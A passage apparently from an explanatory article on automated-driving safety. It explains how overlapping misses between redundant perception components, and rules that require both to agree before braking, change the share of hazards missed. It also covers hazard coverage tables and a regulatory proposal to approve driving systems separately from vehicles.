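0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.01%

| Assumption | Hazards missed in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 |
| Second component misses a tenth of what the first misses | 10 |
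| Independent misses, but 1% of hazards outside both scopes | 101 |

In the last case, perfecting both components would reduce the total only from 101 to 100. Engineers would reduce it far more by assigning the remaining hazards to a component.

The benefit also disappears if the components have to agree before the car brakes, as they do in SMIRK. With independent misses of 1% each, the car would then fail to brake for

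1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

of hazards, nearly twice as many as with one component. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, which is why Borg and colleagues chose it. An engineer who claims that a second component makes a car safer therefore has to specify whether it can trigger the brakes or only veto them.

Engineers can't tell from separate test results how much the components' misses overlap. They have to run the components on the same scenes and count the hazards that all of them miss, which is difficult if the components come from different suppliers. At the October meeting, the United Kingdom presented a paper on approving a driving system separately from the vehicle that carries it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would allow independent audits and avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle type. But regulators would find it hard to split the requirements, companies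 might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could be unclear.

A vehicle maker can look for uncovered hazards with a table with one row for each hazard and one column for each component. In the Autoware design, the row for a temporary "ramp closed" sign would be empty, because no component reads road signs. The maker would see this gap before any car drove into a work zone, as Waymo's cars did in Phoenix. The table can't reveal a hazard that nobody has listed, so the search for unknown scenarios under ISO 21448 has to continue once the cars are on the road.
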